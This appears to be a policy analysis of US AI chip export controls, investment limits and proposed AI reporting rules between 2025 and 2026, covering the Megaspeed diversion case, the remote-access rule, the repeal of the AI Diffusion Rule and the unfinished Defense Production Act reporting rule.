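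Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, provided computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. American officials also suspected it of diverting chips to China. Shipping a controlled chip to China without a licence was already illegal, but renting Chinese companies access to one in Malaysia was generally lawful under BIS's published opinions.

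The Justice and Commerce Departments described the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025 (ABC News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025*, 2026).

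The affair became a public scandal in November 2026, mainly because of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. News organisations reported that he had had a relationship with Alice Huang, and that American officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. He resigned on 12 November (Associated Press, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, a day after Trump had called for his return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports Trump as saying that, according to the attorney general, officials had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law. Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls.

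Much of the rest is allegation. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which separates public records from anonymous claims, found no charges or court filings as of 1 December. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that Singapore's police had found no offence, though investigations continued.

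The number of chips that reached China is also uncertain. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly going to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that, across all smuggling routes, restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, if each draws about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

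Nanos and colleagues support their estimate with trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sent them, so the gap points to trade through third countries. The figures include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit for shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia suggest that many were AI servers. The statistics are good evidence of large-scale diversion, but they cannot show how much of it involved Megaspeed.

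### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS filed a new interim final rule on 16 November, effective 19 November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, because the idea was older. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had anticipated a draft for industry by September, and the House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

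The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticised Commerce for acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a rupture with China, and said he understood both sides.

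The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is located, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Its main targets are data centres in places such as Malaysia, although Johnson describes it as restricting those in embargoed countries. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips. Centres that already served them have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

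BIS will decide these applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them a smaller security threat. The exemption reduces the burden on some of the largest Chinese internet companies.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. This gives large American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

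#### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is a combined TPP of 12,000,000. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to these customers without crossing the threshold. Nvidia usually sells H100s in servers of eight, so the practical limit is 94 full servers, or 752 chips. For B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each, the limit is 333 chips.

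The rule is meant to block frontier training, but 757 H100s are enough for research, modest training runs and running finished models for customers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 757 H100s, the same training would take 3,683 hours, or about five months. For a leading model in late 2026, the allowance is tiny, less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

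An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among connected buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the total covers "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. Sites with no such link appear to count separately. A Chinese company might therefore stay under the threshold at each of several unlinked sites and use them for separate jobs, but connecting them for one large training run would cause their chips to be counted together.

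#### Early effects and remaining gaps

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers they could not deliver existing orders, and banks paused loans for related projects. These are early reports, and exports could recover once BIS starts granting licences. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

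The rule's treatment of earlier remote access arrangements could lead to disputes. Morrison Foerster calls some of its assertions about them "significant but contestable" and advises companies to consider raising their concerns before comments close on 19 January 2027. BIS would have to reconcile a strict view of those arrangements with its own opinions of 2009 and 2014.

The government also continues to prosecute smuggling. The Department of Justice counts 17 defendants in six investigations under Trump, involving chips worth billions of dollars. It claims an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers all goods, not only chips.

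At the end of 2025, the chip controls are best classified as "kept but tightened", because the H20 needed a licence for the first time and BIS had not yet written the H200 decision into its rules. By December 2026, the controls had loosened for direct sales to China and tightened for data centres elsewhere, so "kept" alone would be an incomplete label. Officials used security arguments both for selling the H200 and for restricting remote access, so the security rationale did not determine whether the controls loosened or tightened.

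### Limits on American investment in Chinese AI

The Treasury's investment limits changed much less. Biden ordered them in August 2023, under a law for emergencies with foreign causes, to keep American money and expertise from helping China develop military and intelligence technology. They meet all three tests of a security rationale. The final rule took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

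American investors may not fund a Chinese developer of an AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They must notify the Treasury of investments in less powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10^23 operations. The rule also bans investment in AI designed exclusively for military or mass surveillance purposes, regardless of how many operations were used to train it.

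Trump kept the programme, and Congress wrote it into statute in the annual defence act he signed on 18 December 2025. The act added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing, extended the limits to several other countries, and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The 2025 rule remains in force until those regulations replace it, so the outcome is "kept" at both dates. A future president can change the details, but ending the programme would now take an act of Congress.

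## The AI Diffusion Rule and the control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect eleven days after the investment limits and had a similar security rationale. BIS issued it as an interim final rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed most of it in November 2026.

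### Three groups of countries

Before the rule, a seller needed no licence to ship advanced AI chips to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to every country, then eased it to different degrees for three groups.

The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally go on buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or let such companies use them to train the most advanced models. At the other extreme, BIS still presumed it would refuse licences for China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule mainly changed the position of the well over 100 countries in between, including India,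 Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland.

BIS limited how much computing power buyers in this middle group could acquire. It set the limits in TPP, so dividing them by 15,832, the TPP of an H100, gives the equivalent number of chips:

| Route for buyers in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, with no licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
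| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country, in total, to the end of 2027 | About 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences, if the country's government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | About 99,800 |
| Companies that BIS had approved as "national validated end users" | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

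Once a country had used up its allocation, BIS would refuse further licences. Validated companies had to pass a security review, and their chips did not count towards the country's total. BIS set these companies' limits about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

Large cloud companies from the favoured group could apply for a single approval that covered data centres almost anywhere. They could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 in India, and up to 250,000 across the middle group.

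### Control list entry 4E091

The rule also applied export controls to AI models for the first time. A new control list entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose training compute as a rough proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

An H100 working at 40% of its full speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, roughly 25 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. A country in the middle group that used its whole allocation of 49,900 H100s on one model could have reached that total in about two months. The chip caps alone would not have stopped middle-group countries from training such models, but BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. An Indian company that trained such a model on Nvidia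 chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to its own office in another country.

BIS focused on weights because a model is useless without them and other parts of its design are often public. Anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A thief can also copy them instantly, and nobody can recall the copies. BIS therefore presumed it would refuse licences to export weights outside the favoured group, though it would license a limited number of chips to the same countries.

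The control had broad exceptions. Companies based in the favoured group could store weights almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries if their facilities met certain security standards by January 2026. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet. Published weights were exempt, even after a limited amount of further training, because BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

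BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal it. The 10^26 threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved, and a Chinese developer could have loosened an American export control by publishing a strong model.

The entry also affected cloud computing. BIS warned American cloud providers that if they trained a covered model for a company outside the favoured group, the customer might export the weights illegally and the provider might share the blame. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this in effect restricted the services cloud companies could sell to Chinese AI developers, which earlier chip rules had not done.

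### The security argument

The rule meets all three tests for a security rationale. BIS issued it under the Export Control Reform Act and developed it over a year with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. In the rule's text, BIS argued that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks, and strengthen foreign armies and mass surveillance.

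Earlier controls were based on the assumption that even a few chips could help a hostile military. The Diffusion Rule also treated large clusters as a risk, even in friendly countries, because the chips or the models might reach an adversary. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were already buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

Partly for safety reasons, BIS wanted the most advanced models to spread in stages, so that experts could understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before the next. It also promised that poorer countries would share in the benefits of AI, and cited the United Nations' development goals. These aims were secondary, but they show that BIS did not see safety and security as separate subjects.

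### Objections from companies and allies

Nvidia called the rule "misguided" on the day BIS released it, and said it would harm innovation and American competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not rely on American ones. Cloud companies would also have to plan their data centres around government quotas. But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule in April 2025 and suggested lowering the amount that buyers in the middle group could get without a licence.

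Allied governments objected to how the rule ranked countries. It divided the European Union's single market because only ten of the 27 members were in the favoured group. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Digital Insider's *US slams brakes on AI Diffusion Rule, hardens chip export curbs* describes governments as insulted by their "second-tier" status, and critics as doubtful that the rule would stop China from getting chips by other routes.

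Later events support BIS's worry about diversion more than they support the Diffusion Rule as a remedy. The Megaspeed case and the trade statistics suggest diversion through Southeast Asia, and in November 2026 the Trump administration itself required licences for four countries there, all of which the rule would have covered. But BIS saw no need at that point for licences on sales to Switzerland or Poland. A narrower rule could have dealt with the known smuggling routes while burdening allies much less.

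### The decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told his enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. Kessler called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

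According to the law firm O'Melveny, the diplomatic concern was about relations with the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and American companies hoped to sell large numbers of chips in the Gulf.

These objections were to the burdens of the rule, and the administration still accepted that advanced models could help an adversary. On the same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, the possible consequences of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips, and how to detect diversion.

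The announcement did not repeal the rule. The web version said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, which contributed to the confusion over sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries. In a mid-2026 review of export controls, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described the rule as unenforced but not formally rescinded.

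Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule. If so, the Commerce Department should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. The department replied that it had only begun a process and had not made a final decision. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May 2026, accepts that argument for the planned repeal but not for the order to stop enforcement. GAO concluded that the order was a rule because it was definitive and applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered.

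The decision had little practical effect. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not submitted the policy to Congress or indicated whether it would. Even if BIS had submitted it, Congress could have overturned the policy only with Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The replacement that BIS did not finish

The 18-month delay probably came from the administration's trouble deciding what should replace the rule. Rulemaking procedure does not explain it, because BIS can repeal an export control without first asking for comments.

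In September 2025, the government published a regulatory agenda that listed the repeal and the replacement as separate projects. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* gives the replacement's title as "Framework for Secure Sharing of Advanced AI Technology with Trusted U.S. Partners Worldwide". BIS said the replacement was needed to keep chips from contributing to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance, much as Biden's officials had said of the original. The replacement's August target date had already passed. BIS listed only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule for repeal, so it was already planning to keep some of it.

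BIS sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS filed the draft as a final rule under the Diffusion Rule's entry, which BIS had renamed "AI Action Plan Implementation".

3DTested's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on Reuters, describes a licensing scheme based on the size of the purchase:

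- **Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.** The buyer would get quick approval.
- **Medium-sized installations.** The buyer would need clearance before applying for a licence, would have to disclose its business activities, and would have to admit American inspectors.
- **200,000 or more GB300s for one organisation in one country.** The buyer's government would negotiate security assurances with Washington, and the buyer would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

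Although the administration had criticized the Diffusion Rule, the draft also had tiers, government assurances and special treatment for the largest clusters. The investment condition was new, and resembled Trump's demand for a share of Nvidia's sales to China. 3DTested warns that the condition could have doubled buyers' costs, but this assumes that BIS would have required a dollar of American investment for every dollar spent abroad, as it reportedly did for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

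BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026) and gave no public explanation. An American official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early stage. That is hard to reconcile with BIS submitting it as a final rule. 3DTested suspects that people in the government disagreed about how to balance security against sales, which is plausible but unproven.

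### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the interim final rule that restricted remote access to chips. The bureau ended the worldwide licence requirement and noted that the government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster lists the weights entry, 4E091, and several licence exceptions among the provisions removed. Two parts of the Diffusion Rule remained.

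One is an exception for manufacturing, which lets companies send controlled chips and related items without a licence to private businesses that develop, make or store such products, as long as the final customers are outside the embargoed countries and Macau. Businesses using the exception must keep count of the items that enter and leave each site, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the original regulation. The exception probably became more useful in November 2026, because the new licence requirements covered Malaysia and Thailand, where many companies package chips or assemble servers.

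The other is the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips. Before 2025, American export law applied to an advanced chip made in Taiwan only if it was going to certain countries or to companies based in embargoed ones. The Diffusion Rule removed that limit. Without this change, BIS would have struggled to require a licence for a Taiwanese-made chip going to Malaysia or Brazil, or to a data centre elsewhere that served Chinese customers. The new controls of November 2026 therefore depend on a provision that Biden's officials wrote.

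The new limits on remote access also restored part of 4E091's effect on cloud computing, though they depend on the number of chips and not on how much training a model has had. BIS did not replace the restriction on the weights themselves. But the government had not given up on applying export controls to models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had used them against two models that Anthropic had already released.

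### Why the security rationale did not save it

The Trump administration kept the foundry rule, which BIS had issued within days of the Diffusion Rule, in the same legal form and also for national security. But the foundry rule mainly hindered Chinese companies, while the Diffusion Rule limited American companies' sales to countries that the United States wanted as customers and partners.

Two rules are too few to settle the matter, and the Diffusion Rule was also much larger and more closely associated with Biden. But the parts that BIS kept fit the same pattern. The manufacturing exception reduces costs for industry, and the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips helps BIS enforce controls aimed at China.

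A security rationale protects a measure less when opponents can argue that removing it would make the country more secure, and the rule's opponents could argue this. The Export Control Reform Act treats American technological leadership as a matter of national security, and in January 2025 BIS cited it to justify letting American companies build some of their clusters abroad. The Trump administration took this idea further, arguing that dropping the rule would help the United States keep its "global AI dominance".

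The rule counts as "suspended" at the end of 2025, because it was still law but BIS had stopped applying it. By December 2026 the country caps and the weights control count as "withdrawn", because the licence requirements for five countries are not a near equivalent of a worldwide system, and no later rule puts a general licence requirement on the weights of the most capable closed models. The manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign-made chip rule count as "kept".

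## Mandatory reporting by AI developers and cloud providers

Two Biden-era reporting rules were still proposals when the administration changed on 20 January 2025, and neither appears to have become final by December 2026. One would have required developers of the most powerful models to report regularly to the government. The other would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report the large models those customers trained. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had become law before the Trump administration abandoned it.

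### What section 4.2 required

In section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies would have to report "on an ongoing basis" their training plans, security measures and red-team results, who owned and held the model weights, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

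Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to disclose its location and total computing power, even if they had no plans to train a model.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model by what it could do, which a developer can't know for certain before training it. Biden therefore set provisional thresholds based on computing power and told the department to update them. The reporting requirements covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also covered any computing cluster whose machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

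Divided by the speed of an H100, the cluster threshold comes to:

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its full speed, would need about 29 days to perform the 10^26 operations that make a model reportable.

### The power to demand information

Biden's order relied on section 705 of the DPA. It lets the president obtain reports and records from anyone, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony, but only as far as he thinks "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act. Since the act is meant to prepare American industry for national defence, the government has to explain what its questions have to do with defence, and can't use section 705 merely because a company's products might endanger the public.

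Congress has made that easier by repeatedly widening the act's definition of "national defense" since the Korean War. The definition now includes homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

BIS had already used section 705 to survey industries that mattered to the armed forces. Bullock (2024) notes in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Institute for Law and AI) that it had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. These surveys usually ended after a single long assessment.

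The first step under Biden's order followed this approach. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The order required ongoing reporting, which one survey could not provide, so BIS also needed a rule.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and to anyone in the United States. They would have to email BIS every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October.

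BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification. A company that had reported once would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

The proposal raised the network speed threshold in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. A company could therefore no longer avoid reporting by spreading a cluster across several well-connected buildings. BIS left biological models for a separate survey.

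Few companies would have had to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all large technology firms, exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

The rule was important because BIS could add its own questions to the required ones about training, weights and red-team results. Bullock considered the proposal potentially the most significant American AI regulation yet, even though it mainly required companies to send a few emails, because officials would regularly receive information and gain experience interpreting it. Companies already shared some safety information voluntarily, but the rule would let BIS decide what they shared and when, and companies that refused could face civil and criminal penalties.

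The maximum fine for ignoring a demand under section 705 is $10,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s.

### Was it really about defence?

BIS argued in the Federal Register that military suppliers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could further improve their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, and whether to encourage more of them.

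BIS extended this reasoning to safety. Officials needed to know how developers trained and tested their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon or vehicle could kill people. They also needed to know about cybersecurity, because the armed forces could not depend on a model that an attacker could disable or manipulate. And because the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who used such models, BIS wanted test results on whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself.

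This approach treated almost everything a safety regulator would want to know as information about the defence industry. Prominent Republicans had called such uses of the DPA unlawful soon after Biden signed the order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment on the rule that the DPA was an emergency statute, which the government should not use in normal times for purposes not directly linked to defence production.

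President George H. W. Bush raised the same worry when he renewed the DPA in 1992. He said that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who owned and worked in American businesses.

Bullock replies that these critics had a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one. Section 705 does not limit the government to one-off surveys, nor does the DPA as a whole limit it to increasing military production. Presidents of both parties had used the act more broadly, for example to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock also cites Jamie Baker, a former federal judge who predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on AI companies would cause controversy but considered the authority clear and strong.

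The reply is convincing as a reading of the statute, but the concern about power remains, because BIS's reasoning would justify permanent reporting by almost any industry whose products the armed forces might buy. Whether a model can copy itself also has little to do with procurement, although it may have more to do with homeland security.

The reporting duty therefore has a mixed rationale. It passes the test of legal authority because the DPA is a defence law. On stated purpose, the order put "safe, reliable, and effective AI" first, while the proposed rule put defence first. The rule's wording deserves less weight because section 705 left BIS no other way to justify its questions. Supporters argued for reporting mainly on safety grounds. Bullock, for example, described it as a first step towards regulating frontier models and quoted researchers who wanted it because of the risks those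 models posed.

### The comments and the end of the work

The companies that would have had to report mostly accepted mandatory reporting, and no leading developer objected to it in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time for answers, adjust some definitions and handle the information securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to request only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. That acceptance made a lawsuit unlikely, since a challenger would probably have to be one of the companies the rule covered.

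Comments closed on 11 October 2024, which left the Biden administration 101 days to finish the rule. BIS issued three major sets of chip controls in the administration's last two months, but no final reporting rule. The reporting rule was probably a lower priority. Unlike the chip controls, a rule under the DPA generally needs at least 30 days of public comment first, but BIS had already met that requirement, so procedure alone doesn't explain why it didn't finish.

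Trump's regulatory freeze then halted the rule, and the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to write it. BIS still had the legal power to continue, because its authority to use section 705 came from Executive Order 13603, which Obama signed in 2012 and which the proposal cited alongside Biden's order. The new administration could have deleted the references to Biden's order and finished the rule, but there is no public sign that it tried.

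Bullock predicted that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. The next administration did change course, but there was no binding reporting rule for it to repeal.

### What happened to the Defense Production Act

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Even so, the act lapsed at the end of 30 September 2025, for the first time since 1990 and 1991, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods since then:

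| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Annual defence act for 2019 | August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Stopgap spending law | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defence act for 2026 | 18 December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap spending law | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

Section 705, which lets the government demand information, lapses with the rest of the act. The Congressional Research Service lists four sections that don't expire, including those on voluntary agreements with industry and on reviews of foreign investment, but section 705 is not one of them. The act lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, so the government could not use section 705 to make new demands during that time.

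If BIS had finished its rule, the quarterly deadline of 15 October 2025 would have fallen during the DPA's lapse, and a company could have argued that it had no duty to report. Unlike the chip controls, the rule would have depended on Congress renewing the DPA.

In early December 2026, the DPA is in force but about to expire again. In the most recent stopgap law, Congress changed the DPA's expiry date in the U.S. Code through a separate clause, listed with extensions for grain standards and food aid. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported on 24 November that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap. It would renew the DPA only if Congress included a similar clause.

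The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would let the president force companies to prioritise government contracts only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency.

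The bill has no such limit for section 705. It would keep the power to demand information, raise the maximum fine for refusing from $10,000 to $100,000, and bar the president from using the power to collect sensitive personal information. It would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. A future administration could therefore require reports from AI developers on a firmer legal basis than the Biden administration had.

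But the bill had no Senate counterpart by August. Representative Warren Davidson had offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

### The cloud customer rule

Trump began the effort to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, he signed Executive Order 13984, which gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose the rules. The order targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, launched attacks from them and disappeared before investigators could identify them.

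The Biden administration kept the project but moved slowly. The department asked for early comments in September 2021 and published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. By then, Executive Order 14110 had added AI to the project. Section 4.2(c) of the order required the department to make American cloud providers report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

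The proposed rule called for checks similar to those that banks make on new customers. Each provider would need a written programme for collecting and verifying foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and contact information, and would have to certify the programme to the department every year. A provider that learned of a covered training run would have 15 days to report it. The department could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in countries where many attackers obtained American cloud services.

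Until the department set its own test, Executive Order 14110 treated a model as potentially useful for cyberattacks if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the order's threshold. Providers would therefore have had to report very few training runs, although they would have had to identify many customers.

| | Developer reporting | Cloud customer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Biden's order of October 2023 | Trump's order of January 2021, which Biden extended to AI |
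| Proposed | 11 September 2024 | 29 January 2024 |
| Legal power | Section 705 of the DPA | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Who would report | American developers and owners of large clusters | American cloud providers |
| Whose activity | Their own | Their foreign customers' |
| Regular duty | Quarterly notices | Identity checks and annual certification |

The cloud rule meets all three tests of a security rationale. It was based on a law for emergencies with foreign causes, its stated aim was to stop foreign cyberattacks, and officials in both administrations defended it on that ground. Because it did not depend on the DPA, it was not affected by the dispute over the meaning of national defence or by the DPA's lapse in 2025.

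Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, but the department did not finalize it in the almost nine months before Biden left office. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he cancelled the instructions on AI training and resellers but left his own earlier Executive Order 13984 in place, so the department could still have finalized the identity checks under that order. It appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026.

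The remote access rule of November 2026 deals with part of the same problem, but it regulates chip suppliers and mainly concerns Chinese customers. The cloud rule would have put the duty on cloud providers and covered customers from every foreign country. Chip suppliers may now ask data centres who their customers are, but the rule creates no general duty for American cloud companies to verify foreign customers or report what they train.

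### Unfinished or rejected?

Both measures count as "never finished" at the end of 2025 and in December 2026. The cloud rule failed mostly because no final rule was issued in nearly six years, despite a clear security rationale and the support of two presidents. Trump could hardly reject a rationale he had supplied, and the Biden administration had four years to complete the work. Cost may have contributed to the delay, because identity checks would have affected many providers and customers, and industry groups warned that foreign customers would switch to competitors abroad.

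The developer rule was easy to drop because it was never finalized, but finalizing it would probably not have saved it. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Executive Order 14110, and a final rule would have been subject to the review that Trump ordered on 23 January 2025. Trump could also have told BIS not to enforce it, as happened with the Diffusion Rule.

Trump's later use of the DPA suggests he had no general objection to reading "national defence" broadly. In October 2026 he turned to the act to increase petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The same month, Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticised both parties for expanding the definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. Industrial surveys have also continued.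 In November, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in defence production.

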